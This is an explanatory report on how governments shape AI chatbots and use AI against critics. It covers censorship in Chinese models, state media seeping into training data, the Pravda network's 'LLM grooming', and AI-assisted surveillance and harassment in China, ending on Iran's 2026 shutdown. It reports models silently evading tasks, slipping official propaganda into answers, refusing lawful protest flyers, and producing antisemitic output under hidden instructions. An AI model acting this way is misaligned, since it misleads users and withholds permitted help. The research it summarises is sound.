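In Chinese, the effect of mobilisation was almost the same, at 29.2 points, but the gap between China and other countries was much smaller, partly because the models more often avoided the task without openly refusing it. Such evasions made up 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a study that counts only refusals will miss a good deal of censorship in the language most Chinese users write in.

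The experiment can't show that Chinese law caused any of these refusals. Companies may be over-cautious because the rules are vague, training models to refuse other harmful requests may have made them refuse political ones too, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training data. The US models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although they didn't need a Chinese regulator's approval, so something other than regulation can produce part of the effect.

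The evidence from comparing countries is even weaker. Liu and colleagues checked whether the Chinese models' extra refusals were concentrated on political requests rather than on other harmful ones. They found a difference of 18.4 points, but with four models from each country, about a quarter of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups would produce a difference at least that large. Leaving out two of the US models made the difference disappear. The results for the two downloadable models also don't establish whether the restrictions remain in downloaded copies, because one of the two is American.

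### Effects on questions about other countries

Restrictions meant for China can also distort answers about other places. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced the answer with official Chinese positions about one time in three, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so about one time in four. When asked how Australia sees the international order, Kimi soon began discussing the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Sensitive topics triggered these replacements whether or not the country was friendly to China.

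On the ten most affected topics, the share of answers dominated by Chinese positions rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin, though Qwen did about equally badly in both languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, found almost no difference between Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The two tests used different questions and may have accessed the models differently, so changing the language may help with some services but not others.

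CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers. It also accessed the models through an intermediary that passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. Its figures therefore describe what users of that intermediary might see but can't show whether the restrictions are in the models' weights.

### Does alignment research help censors?

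Chinese companies build censorship into chatbots with methods that developers everywhere use. They filter data, train models on people's preferences and put classifiers around their services. These are standard methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers are therefore unintentionally building a toolkit for censors.

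They argue that the methods work for any set of values, so the result depends on who chooses the values. Training that teaches a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can also teach it to withhold the history of a massacre, and a more accurate classifier is better at catching both. Governments are not the only ones who can choose. Elon Musk promised to correct answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. After it was instructed to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

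Ball and Hackemann consider the reply that governments can censor AI without alignment. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the image test suggests that simple filters do much of the censoring on Alibaba's service. The Chinese government could still use both methods if all alignment research stopped.

That reply works for blocking, but less well for the chatbot that the Chinese standard requires, which must refuse 95% of one set of questions and no more than 5% of another. The models that Liu and colleagues tested aren't yet that precise, since they refuse much criticism that they can recognise as harmless to public order. Better alignment could correct this, giving users more help with ordinary complaints and the government censorship closer to the selective kind it used before.

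Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue, because badly aligned models also hurt people and the danger grows as AI systems act more independently. They ask for public tests of what models suppress, access for independent auditors, and enough competition that users can choose another model. Competition is most needed in countries whose governments decide which models people may use, but it will help least there.

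### Other governments

Other governments besides China's also want chatbots to follow their line. Ball and Hackemann, citing the advocacy group Freedom House, name Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran among the countries with reports of state intervention or of attempts to build models that fit the government's agenda. They give no test results for these models, and the reports of what governments want don't establish whether the models work or whether anyone uses them.

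A government that can't afford to train a model from scratch could download a Chinese one and adapt it. The built-in restrictions would be only partly useful. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 86% of requests about China but only 24% of the same requests about other countries, so the government of Belarus or Vietnam would have to add most of its own restrictions. But when CEIAS asked Kimi how various countries treat their political opposition, 69% of its answers in English shifted to official Chinese positions. Such answers would keep criticism from the user, even if they did little to promote the local government.

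## Can state media shape chatbots the state does not regulate?

A government can influence a chatbot without regulating the company that makes it. Developers train LLMs on text from the internet, and in countries with little press freedom the government writes, selects or censors much of that text. The main evidence that this affects US chatbots is *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues that Nature published in May 2026. Margaret Roberts, whose research on the Great Firewall appears above, is a co-author. The researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together.

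### State media in the training data

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched a public training dataset for state-coordinated media, which is news that a government has written, scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. The dataset was the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large collection of web pages for training LLMs. They compared its pages with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

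About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known Chinese government or news website, so most of the official wording had reached the dataset through other sites.

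OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state media. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five models the first ten words of each, and compared the models' endings with the real ones. An ending counted as memorised if turning it into the original meant changing less than 40% of the characters. By this measure, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese websites, such as copyright disclaimers.

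The researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised, so these figures don't mean that the models had memorised 3–10% of Chinese state media. The test is good evidence that the models' training data included official wording, but a model could complete a slogan about the party's "Four Confidences" without being any more favourable to the party in its other answers.

### What extra training did to one model

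The third study tested whether training on state media changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained copies of it on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary web pages. They then gave every copy the same English-language training in how to answer questions. They asked 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

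After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. About half would be expected if the extra text had no effect. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

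Some of the changes were large. The original model answered that China is an autocracy. After further training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". A copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that China is autocratic.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the training data, so it is the strongest evidence that state media can cause the effect. It can't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude, because the small model was trained on the Chinese articles near the end of its training, and later training data tends to have more influence. A commercial developer mixes such articles with far more text from other sources, then trains the model further on how to respond.

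### The same question in Chinese and English

A model tends to draw more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. If state media has influenced it, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this on commercial models. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how you define "democracy".

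Waight and colleagues first had nine research assistants compare pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. Each pair was translated into the same language so that the assistants could not see which answer came from a Chinese prompt. They picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other subjects, which is about what guessing would produce.

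The researchers then tested more models, using an LLM as the judge. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

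One harmless explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other news about similar events, so writers' opinions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Censorship may also have skewed the ordinary pages by removing critical ones before anyone collected them.

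The fifth study repeated the comparison with real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar. In a separate sample of political conversations from WildChat, half of the users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, while 30% wanted information or opinions. Favourable wording may therefore spread through texts that people write with a chatbot's help as well as through its answers.

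China blocks ChatGPT, so many people who use it in Chinese presumably live abroad or bypass the Great Firewall. The Chinese government has little direct control over what these users read.

### Beyond China

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern appears elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This excludes languages such as Spanish, in which many governments influence what people write. They gave four models 6,051 prompts, 4,941 of them about the 37 countries, and compared answers in the local language with answers in English.

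The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the local-language answers were to its government. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages don't make a model's answers more favourable to governments in general.

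This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent writing exists in their languages. The researchers expect the influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that few people elsewhere write in. They found signs of a similar effect in answers about national vaccine schedules, so any institution that dominates a subject in a small language may have this influence, even if it censors no one.

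### Newer models

The models in these studies were old by the time Nature published the research. The researchers collected commercial models' answers between November 2023 and early 2025, mainly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the third generation of Claude. They have since repeated three of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, part of this replication, again found more favourable local-language answers in countries with less press freedom.

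The newer models also completed more of the state media phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the method changed. For the newer models, the researchers added an instruction to continue the text without comment and began looking for the memorised words anywhere in the answer.

Comparing languages can also miss a model that favours a government in all of them. *Cross-Model Audit* gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose answers are so favourable to China in both languages that the gap between them is small. A US developer could also close the gap by translating every question into English behind the scenes, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would not remove the influence.

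The researchers believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its propaganda for human readers, and state outlets usually make their articles free to read, so AI companies can easily collect them. Independent newspapers need income, so many charge for access, and some, including the New York Times, are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. The researchers found no evidence that any government had tried to change chatbots' answers through state media, but they expect governments to try.

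### Refusing to criticise some governments

US chatbots may also apply authoritarian restrictions to users in free countries. The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026 and published the results in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The Board is an independent body that rules on what Meta may remove from its platforms. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in this research.

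The Board tested ten commercial models: two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one each from Meta and xAI. It sent its requests in English from an internet address in Australia. Half were about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish criticism of those in power. The other half were about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which either have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them. For each place, the Board made seven kinds of request about four targets, such as the leader by name or the government as a whole. It sent each request five times and received 13,524 responses.

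These are the refusal rates, in per cent:

| Requests | Places that allow criticism | Places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a protest flyer or a satirical limerick | 14 | 34 |
| Say whether a leader has done a good job, deserves support, or deserves protest | 41 | 41 |
| Justify violence, or write a limerick about it | 94 | 92 |

The difference appeared only in the first row. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal in that row were 8.6 times as high for places that punish criticism as for places that do not. The estimate is imprecise because the test covered only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27.

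Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, and GPT-5.2 refused at similar rates whether or not the place allows criticism. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about places that allow criticism and 30% of the others, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the Board calls it Claude Sonnet 4), which refused 16% and 59%. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand.

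Models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits what Liu and colleagues found about requests to mobilise people.

### Why the models refused

The Board could not establish the cause. It suggests that models may have picked up biases from their training data, that later training may have made them too cautious, or that companies may have restricted them to avoid legal trouble. The models' own explanations are little help. Claude refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it does not target any political figure in any country, but it had written one against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarch, but those laws don't explain why it refused to write a flyer for a user in Australia.

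Local law is at best part of the explanation. Turkey punishes criticism of its leaders, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested against President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other four places that allow criticism. These models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems, and Taiwan is sensitive mainly because the Chinese government claims it.

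The models' opinions also suggest caution more than sympathy. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow criticism. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in countries that punish it, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the answers advising against protest in freer countries. Such a warning might protect somebody in Riyadh, but refusing to write a flyer for someone planning a lawful protest in Brisbane has much the same effect as censorship.

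This makes the refusals different from the effect that Waight and colleagues describe, in which a model answers but gives a more favourable account. The influence of Thai-language state media could not easily explain why a model declines, in English, to criticise the Thai king but criticises the British one. The Board's test was narrow, however. It was run only in English, with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, and did not cover the apps that most people use.

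The companies have not given their own explanation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in August that Meta had declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not responded (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known apparent attempt to influence chatbots is the Russian Pravda network, a group of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network is aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

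State media articles could influence a chatbot by ending up in its training data or by turning up when it searches the web to answer a question. Blocking state media websites would quickly solve the second problem but not the first.

In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based "news" network (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*). The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). All ten repeated some of the network's misinformation, and seven cited its articles as sources (BGNES, *Russian misinformation infects AI chatbots*).

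*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third treated it as one side of conflicting reports.

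The authors criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting against the chatbots some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test included five of NewsGuard's questions, and the 160 answers to those produced 14 of the 34 citations. The other 20 came from questions they had written to match obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none.

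They conclude that the cause is usually a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. If so, most people will rarely see Pravda's claims in a chatbot's answers. Deliberate influence is still possible, though, because a network that publishes millions of articles can fill many voids and create new ones by inventing stories that no newspaper has covered.

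The low figures are the better guide to what ordinary users saw in English in 2025, because the researchers published their questions and distinguished answers that repeated a claim from answers that debunked it. They are a poor guide to other languages because, if Waight and colleagues are right, a flood of similar articles should have the most influence in languages with little other text, and Pravda publishes in dozens of languages. The study was also small and lasted one day, and the researchers could not rule out that some false answers were ordinary mistakes.

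The network has continued to grow in places that chatbots may draw on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's websites cited on Wikipedia and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that content from Kremlin-linked media remained easy to reach in the European Union despite EU sanctions on those outlets.

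### Can developers remove the influence?

At least one developer already filters propaganda out of its training data. The team behind TildeOpen, an LLM meant to serve different languages more equally, removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this as the first such effort that the team knows of.

Developers could use a list of banned websites against the Pravda network, whose addresses researchers have collected. A list would work much less well against Chinese state media, because 88% of the matching pages that Waight and colleagues found were not on a known government or news site. Developers would have to look for state media's wording instead. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, told Tang that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent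 sources, and could test their models in several languages.

Refusals may be easier to fix, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests for flyers and limericks. But those two models were also the most likely to write about violence against leaders, so a company that only loosens its restrictions may make its model more likely to do the same. The Board asks companies to publish the demands they receive from governments and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. US companies, unlike developers in China, are free to make these changes.

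## How is AI used to monitor and harass critics?

Security services and their contractors use AI to find what critics say, build files on them, and flood them with messages or intimidate them. AI does much of the reading, sorting and writing, but people still choose the targets, manage the fake accounts and deliver threats in person.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies that have banned suspicious users, or from the papers of Chinese contractors. The AI companies see only what people do with their own products, and the contractors have a reason to overstate what their systems can do.

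### Finding critical speech

Monitoring software collects posts, sorts them by subject and tone, and alerts an analyst when a sensitive topic starts to spread. Eefung Software, a company in Changsha, sells such tools to government and corporate clients. Ryan and colleagues report the company's marketing claim that one tool makes producing reports on public opinion more than ten times as efficient. Even in this claim, the company assumes that analysts will use the tool and add their own judgement.

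Some people who design or sell these tools have asked ChatGPT for help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found people using ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a similar tool. They claimed it sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

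OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes another case, in which a user asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it. The same group of accounts asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. This sounds like police work, though OpenAI could not establish who employed the people using the accounts. Even if somebody built the system, an official would still have to decide who counts as a key person, what counts as harmful and how to respond to an alert.

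These cases are good evidence that people with apparent links to the Chinese state want such tools, but not that the tools work. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used the probe. It calls its 2025 findings a "limited snapshot", because they concern individual users rather than institutions. OpenAI can't see a police force running a Chinese model on its own computers, so a rise or fall in the number of cases it publishes is weak evidence of how much monitoring there is.

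### Monitoring minority languages

Automated monitoring works less well in languages with little text to learn from. DeepSeek and other large commercial models from China handle the country's minority languages poorly, according to Ryan and colleagues. Censorship systems built on Chinese-language models therefore miss many posts in these languages, which helps explain why platforms still look for reviewers who can read Uyghur or Tibetan. The markets are too small to interest most companies. About 12 million Uyghurs live in China, along with roughly 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians and fewer than 2 million ethnic Koreans. Korean is probably the easiest of the four languages for a model, because South Korea produces so much text.

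The Chinese government is paying researchers to close this gap. In 2023, the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing. The laboratory develops LLMs in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and its website says that it aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". The platform would gather text, pictures, emoticons and videos, track topics, judge people's feelings and give early warnings.

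The laboratory also wants to monitor countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and there are Tibetan communities in India and Nepal.

The laboratory's statements make its purpose clear, but they describe a research goal, not a system in use. The evidence that minority-language models exist is stronger than the evidence that anyone uses them to monitor people. In September 2025, the Tibetan branch of the state-owned operator China Mobile advertised for a contractor to move a Tibetan LLM onto Huawei servers. Ryan and colleagues don't report what the branch used the model for.

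Another Tibetan model, DeepZang, was trained on nearly 70 million pieces of paired Tibetan and Chinese text and more than 30,500 hours of speech in three dialects. Its developers plan to use it in education, healthcare and "grassroots governance", according to *China’s first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The article does not mention monitoring. Software that transcribes a patient's speech for a doctor could also transcribe recorded phone calls for the police, but this use has not been documented.

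Independent tests suggest that the models still have serious weaknesses. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* tested 14 commercial and open-source models on 24,663 items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, and found a gap between their theoretical capability and practical usefulness. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report that the models they tested would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. They conclude that AI is worse at policing these languages than many people assume, and that state-funded progress has not reached the commercial models people use.

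The hate speech test is indirect evidence, however. It shows that the developers' safety training works badly in Kazakh and Mongolian, but a model that writes hate speech may still be able to detect it in posts. Neither set of tests shows how well the Minzu University laboratory's own models work.

A new Chinese law has increased the demand for this kind of monitoring. The legislature adopted it on 12 March 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, according to Wei's *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (2026), a comparison of its drafts. Lopez and Ottinger point to Article 31, which mentions AI and includes a duty to delete and report content, and to Article 52, which directs local governments to strengthen early warning of risks in ethnic affairs. They argue that only AI could realistically do the work of enforcing the law on this scale.

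Demand for monitoring doesn't create the ability to do it. Officials or companies will also have to decide which posts a classifier should learn to flag because, as Amnesty International's *China* (2026) points out, the law bans acts that "undermine ethnic unity" without defining them. At a press conference on 24 June, senior officials confirmed that they consider parts of the law to apply abroad. Chinese rules from 2017 and 2020 had already banned online incitement to ethnic hatred, so the law did not create this kind of censorship.

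### Building a file on a person

A file on a critic combines information from several places, such as social media, travel bookings and police records. AI can help search, match and summarise this information. The most important information is often private, though, and the state gets it from its own police and by using its legal powers over companies.

In 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people on a list were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk". Matching names on two lists is ordinary database work that police could do long before LLMs existed. The danger to Uyghurs comes mainly from the police having both lists and the power to stop people. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user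 had in mind or whether anyone built the system.

Other users asked ChatGPT who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. It may have saved them some reading, but it returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. OpenAI compares some of this activity to what people used to do with a search engine.

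Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, obtained the papers of GoLaxy, a Chinese company, and the university released nearly 400 pages of them in September 2025. The papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates lasting fake identities, the researchers told Lawfare, a website on law and national security. GoLaxy had profiles of more than 2,000 American political and thought leaders, according to GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns*, and there was evidence that it monitored thousands of right-wing influencers and journalists.

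Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already running influence operations. They think the greatest danger is now quiet propaganda that slips into ordinary online conversations, rather than a flood of falsehoods. Defense One (2025) reports that, according to the researchers, GoLaxy had run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

GoLaxy's links to the state are plausible but not fully established. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but GoLaxy describes itself as private, and there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. The claim that it has ties to military and civilian intelligence comes from its own papers. Benson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that he was at first very sceptical of the files.

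Many of the claims about what the system can do come from GoLaxy's own papers. The number of profiles shows that the company collected information on a large scale, but not whether its psychological assessments were accurate or whether anyone used them to change a person's mind. GoLaxy employed nearly 1,000 people, so the system was probably far from automatic.

### Flooding and intimidating critics

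The most detailed description of how Chinese officials harass critics comes from status reports that a user regularly asked ChatGPT to polish. The reports covered "cyber special operations", a programme of covert action against critics in China and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links the user's ChatGPT account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement.

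According to one of these reports, 300 people in the user's province were working on such operations, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the operations involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts in total. The reports described more than 100 tactics and activity on Weibo, WeChat and over 300 foreign platforms. Most of these numbers come only from the user's reports, and an official reporting to superiors may exaggerate.

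The staff used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, and writing posts and internal documents. They seem to have relied mainly on models they could run on their own computers. One monthly report said that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese LLMs, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not verify these experiments, which would not in themselves show routine use.

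Many of the tactics needed people. The reports claimed, for example, that operators had:

- provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguing on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies
- disguised themselves as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law
- forged US county court documents to try to get an account taken down
- put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and posted the pictures online

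AI might help with parts of this work. For instance, the user mentioned AI-generated "screenshots" that operators attached to false complaints. But AI can't physically go to someone's home, and the reports repeatedly stressed the importance of combining online and offline pressure.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations that she held far-right views. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

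ChatGPT's refusal doesn't seem to have stopped the campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, the campaign probably used Chinese models. OpenAI's own report says only that it appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. One of the campaign's accounts on Pixiv, a site for artists, labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

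OpenAI also looked for traces of the operations online. The status report on Takaichi mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found it on several platforms from late October, next to memes that fitted the plan. This strongly supports the status report, because the hashtag was rare and the dates matched. Another status report described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian. Such material did spread in August 2023, but Voice of America had reported on it, so an outsider could have known about it. The matches make it likely that the user had inside knowledge, but they don't confirm the staff numbers or show how much of the work AI did.

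This kind of harassment is older than the models the teams were testing. The fake obituary predates DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, and in 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of harassing critics through fake accounts and breaking into their livestreams. AI may have made these operations cheaper or larger, but nobody has published figures on how many staff they needed before and after they began using AI.

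OpenAI's June 2026 report gives two more examples of contractors or officials using ChatGPT against critics. One group of accounts probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Its staff asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known on X as "Teacher Li", and ChatGPT refused. The other group did get ChatGPT to write large batches of short comments, some of which harassed dissidents. One user in that group called their fake accounts a "water army". Both groups also spread criticism of US technology policy, including the building of data centres for AI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that subject, so its comments on the campaigns' importance deserve more caution than its examples.

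OpenAI's later reports in 2026 focus on foreign propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes a fake Russian research centre and invented Iranian journalists. The Russian centre recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the recruits wrote much of the centre's published material, while the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

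### Does the harassment work?

AI makes text easy to produce, but it doesn't supply an audience. OpenAI's February report describes how a user at Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. An account with over 600,000 followers got the most views, more than 150,000, and an account with 827 followers got the fewest, 57. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, but differences in their wording are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

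The Chinese operations mostly lacked such accounts. None of the Takaichi campaign videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In another update, the user's unit reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments.

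OpenAI can only count the posts it finds, so this evidence is biased towards clumsy operations. The quiet propaganda that Goldstein and Benson fear would be much harder to detect. Operators are also trying to reach more people. The contractor's staff in the June 2026 report planned to give their Facebook accounts believable everyday lives, keep backup accounts and buy advertisements. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in and manage interactions on several platforms automatically.

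View counts are a poor measure of intimidation, which needs to reach only one person. In a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X, the user claimed that operators had posted hostile comments from over 50 fake accounts, sent the owner terrorist images in private messages and filed false complaints. Flooding search results can also hide a critic without persuading anyone. When OpenAI searched X for Hui Bo's name, the top results included many impostors but not his real account, which X had restricted.

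According to the status reports, some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not check most of these claims, but it takes them seriously because of the physical and psychological harassment that came with the online attacks. Three other targets, Li Ying, Hui Bo and the owner of the pro-Taiwan account, still had active accounts on X on 30 November 2025.

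## Where did control tighten fastest in 2025 and 2026, and was AI the cause?

Control tightened fastest in Iran. In January 2026 the government took almost the whole country offline within hours, and most Iranians spent about 108 of the next 138 days cut off from the global internet. Russia's government moved more gradually, through new laws and stronger filters. Kyrgyzstan's president issued a decree putting one state company in charge of the country's international connections. AI did not cause any of these changes, though Russia's regulator has used it to look for VPNs. India and the United States have tightened control in smaller ways, and AI has often been the subject of their rules or the reason given for them.

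### Iran's January shutdown

Protests over the economy began in Tehran on 28 December 2025. At first the authorities disrupted connections only where people gathered, such as the Grand Bazaar and the university districts. Phones there often showed a connection but couldn't load anything, according to *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), a study by the Iranian digital rights group Filterwatch.

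On 8 January, as the protests grew, Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered a nationwide shutdown. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs it from network measurements. International traffic fell almost to zero in a little over two hours. About 98% of Iran's main address space stayed visible to networks abroad, so the routes into the country still existed and filters at the edge of the network were discarding the traffic. The government also cut the domestic network, mobile phones and landlines.

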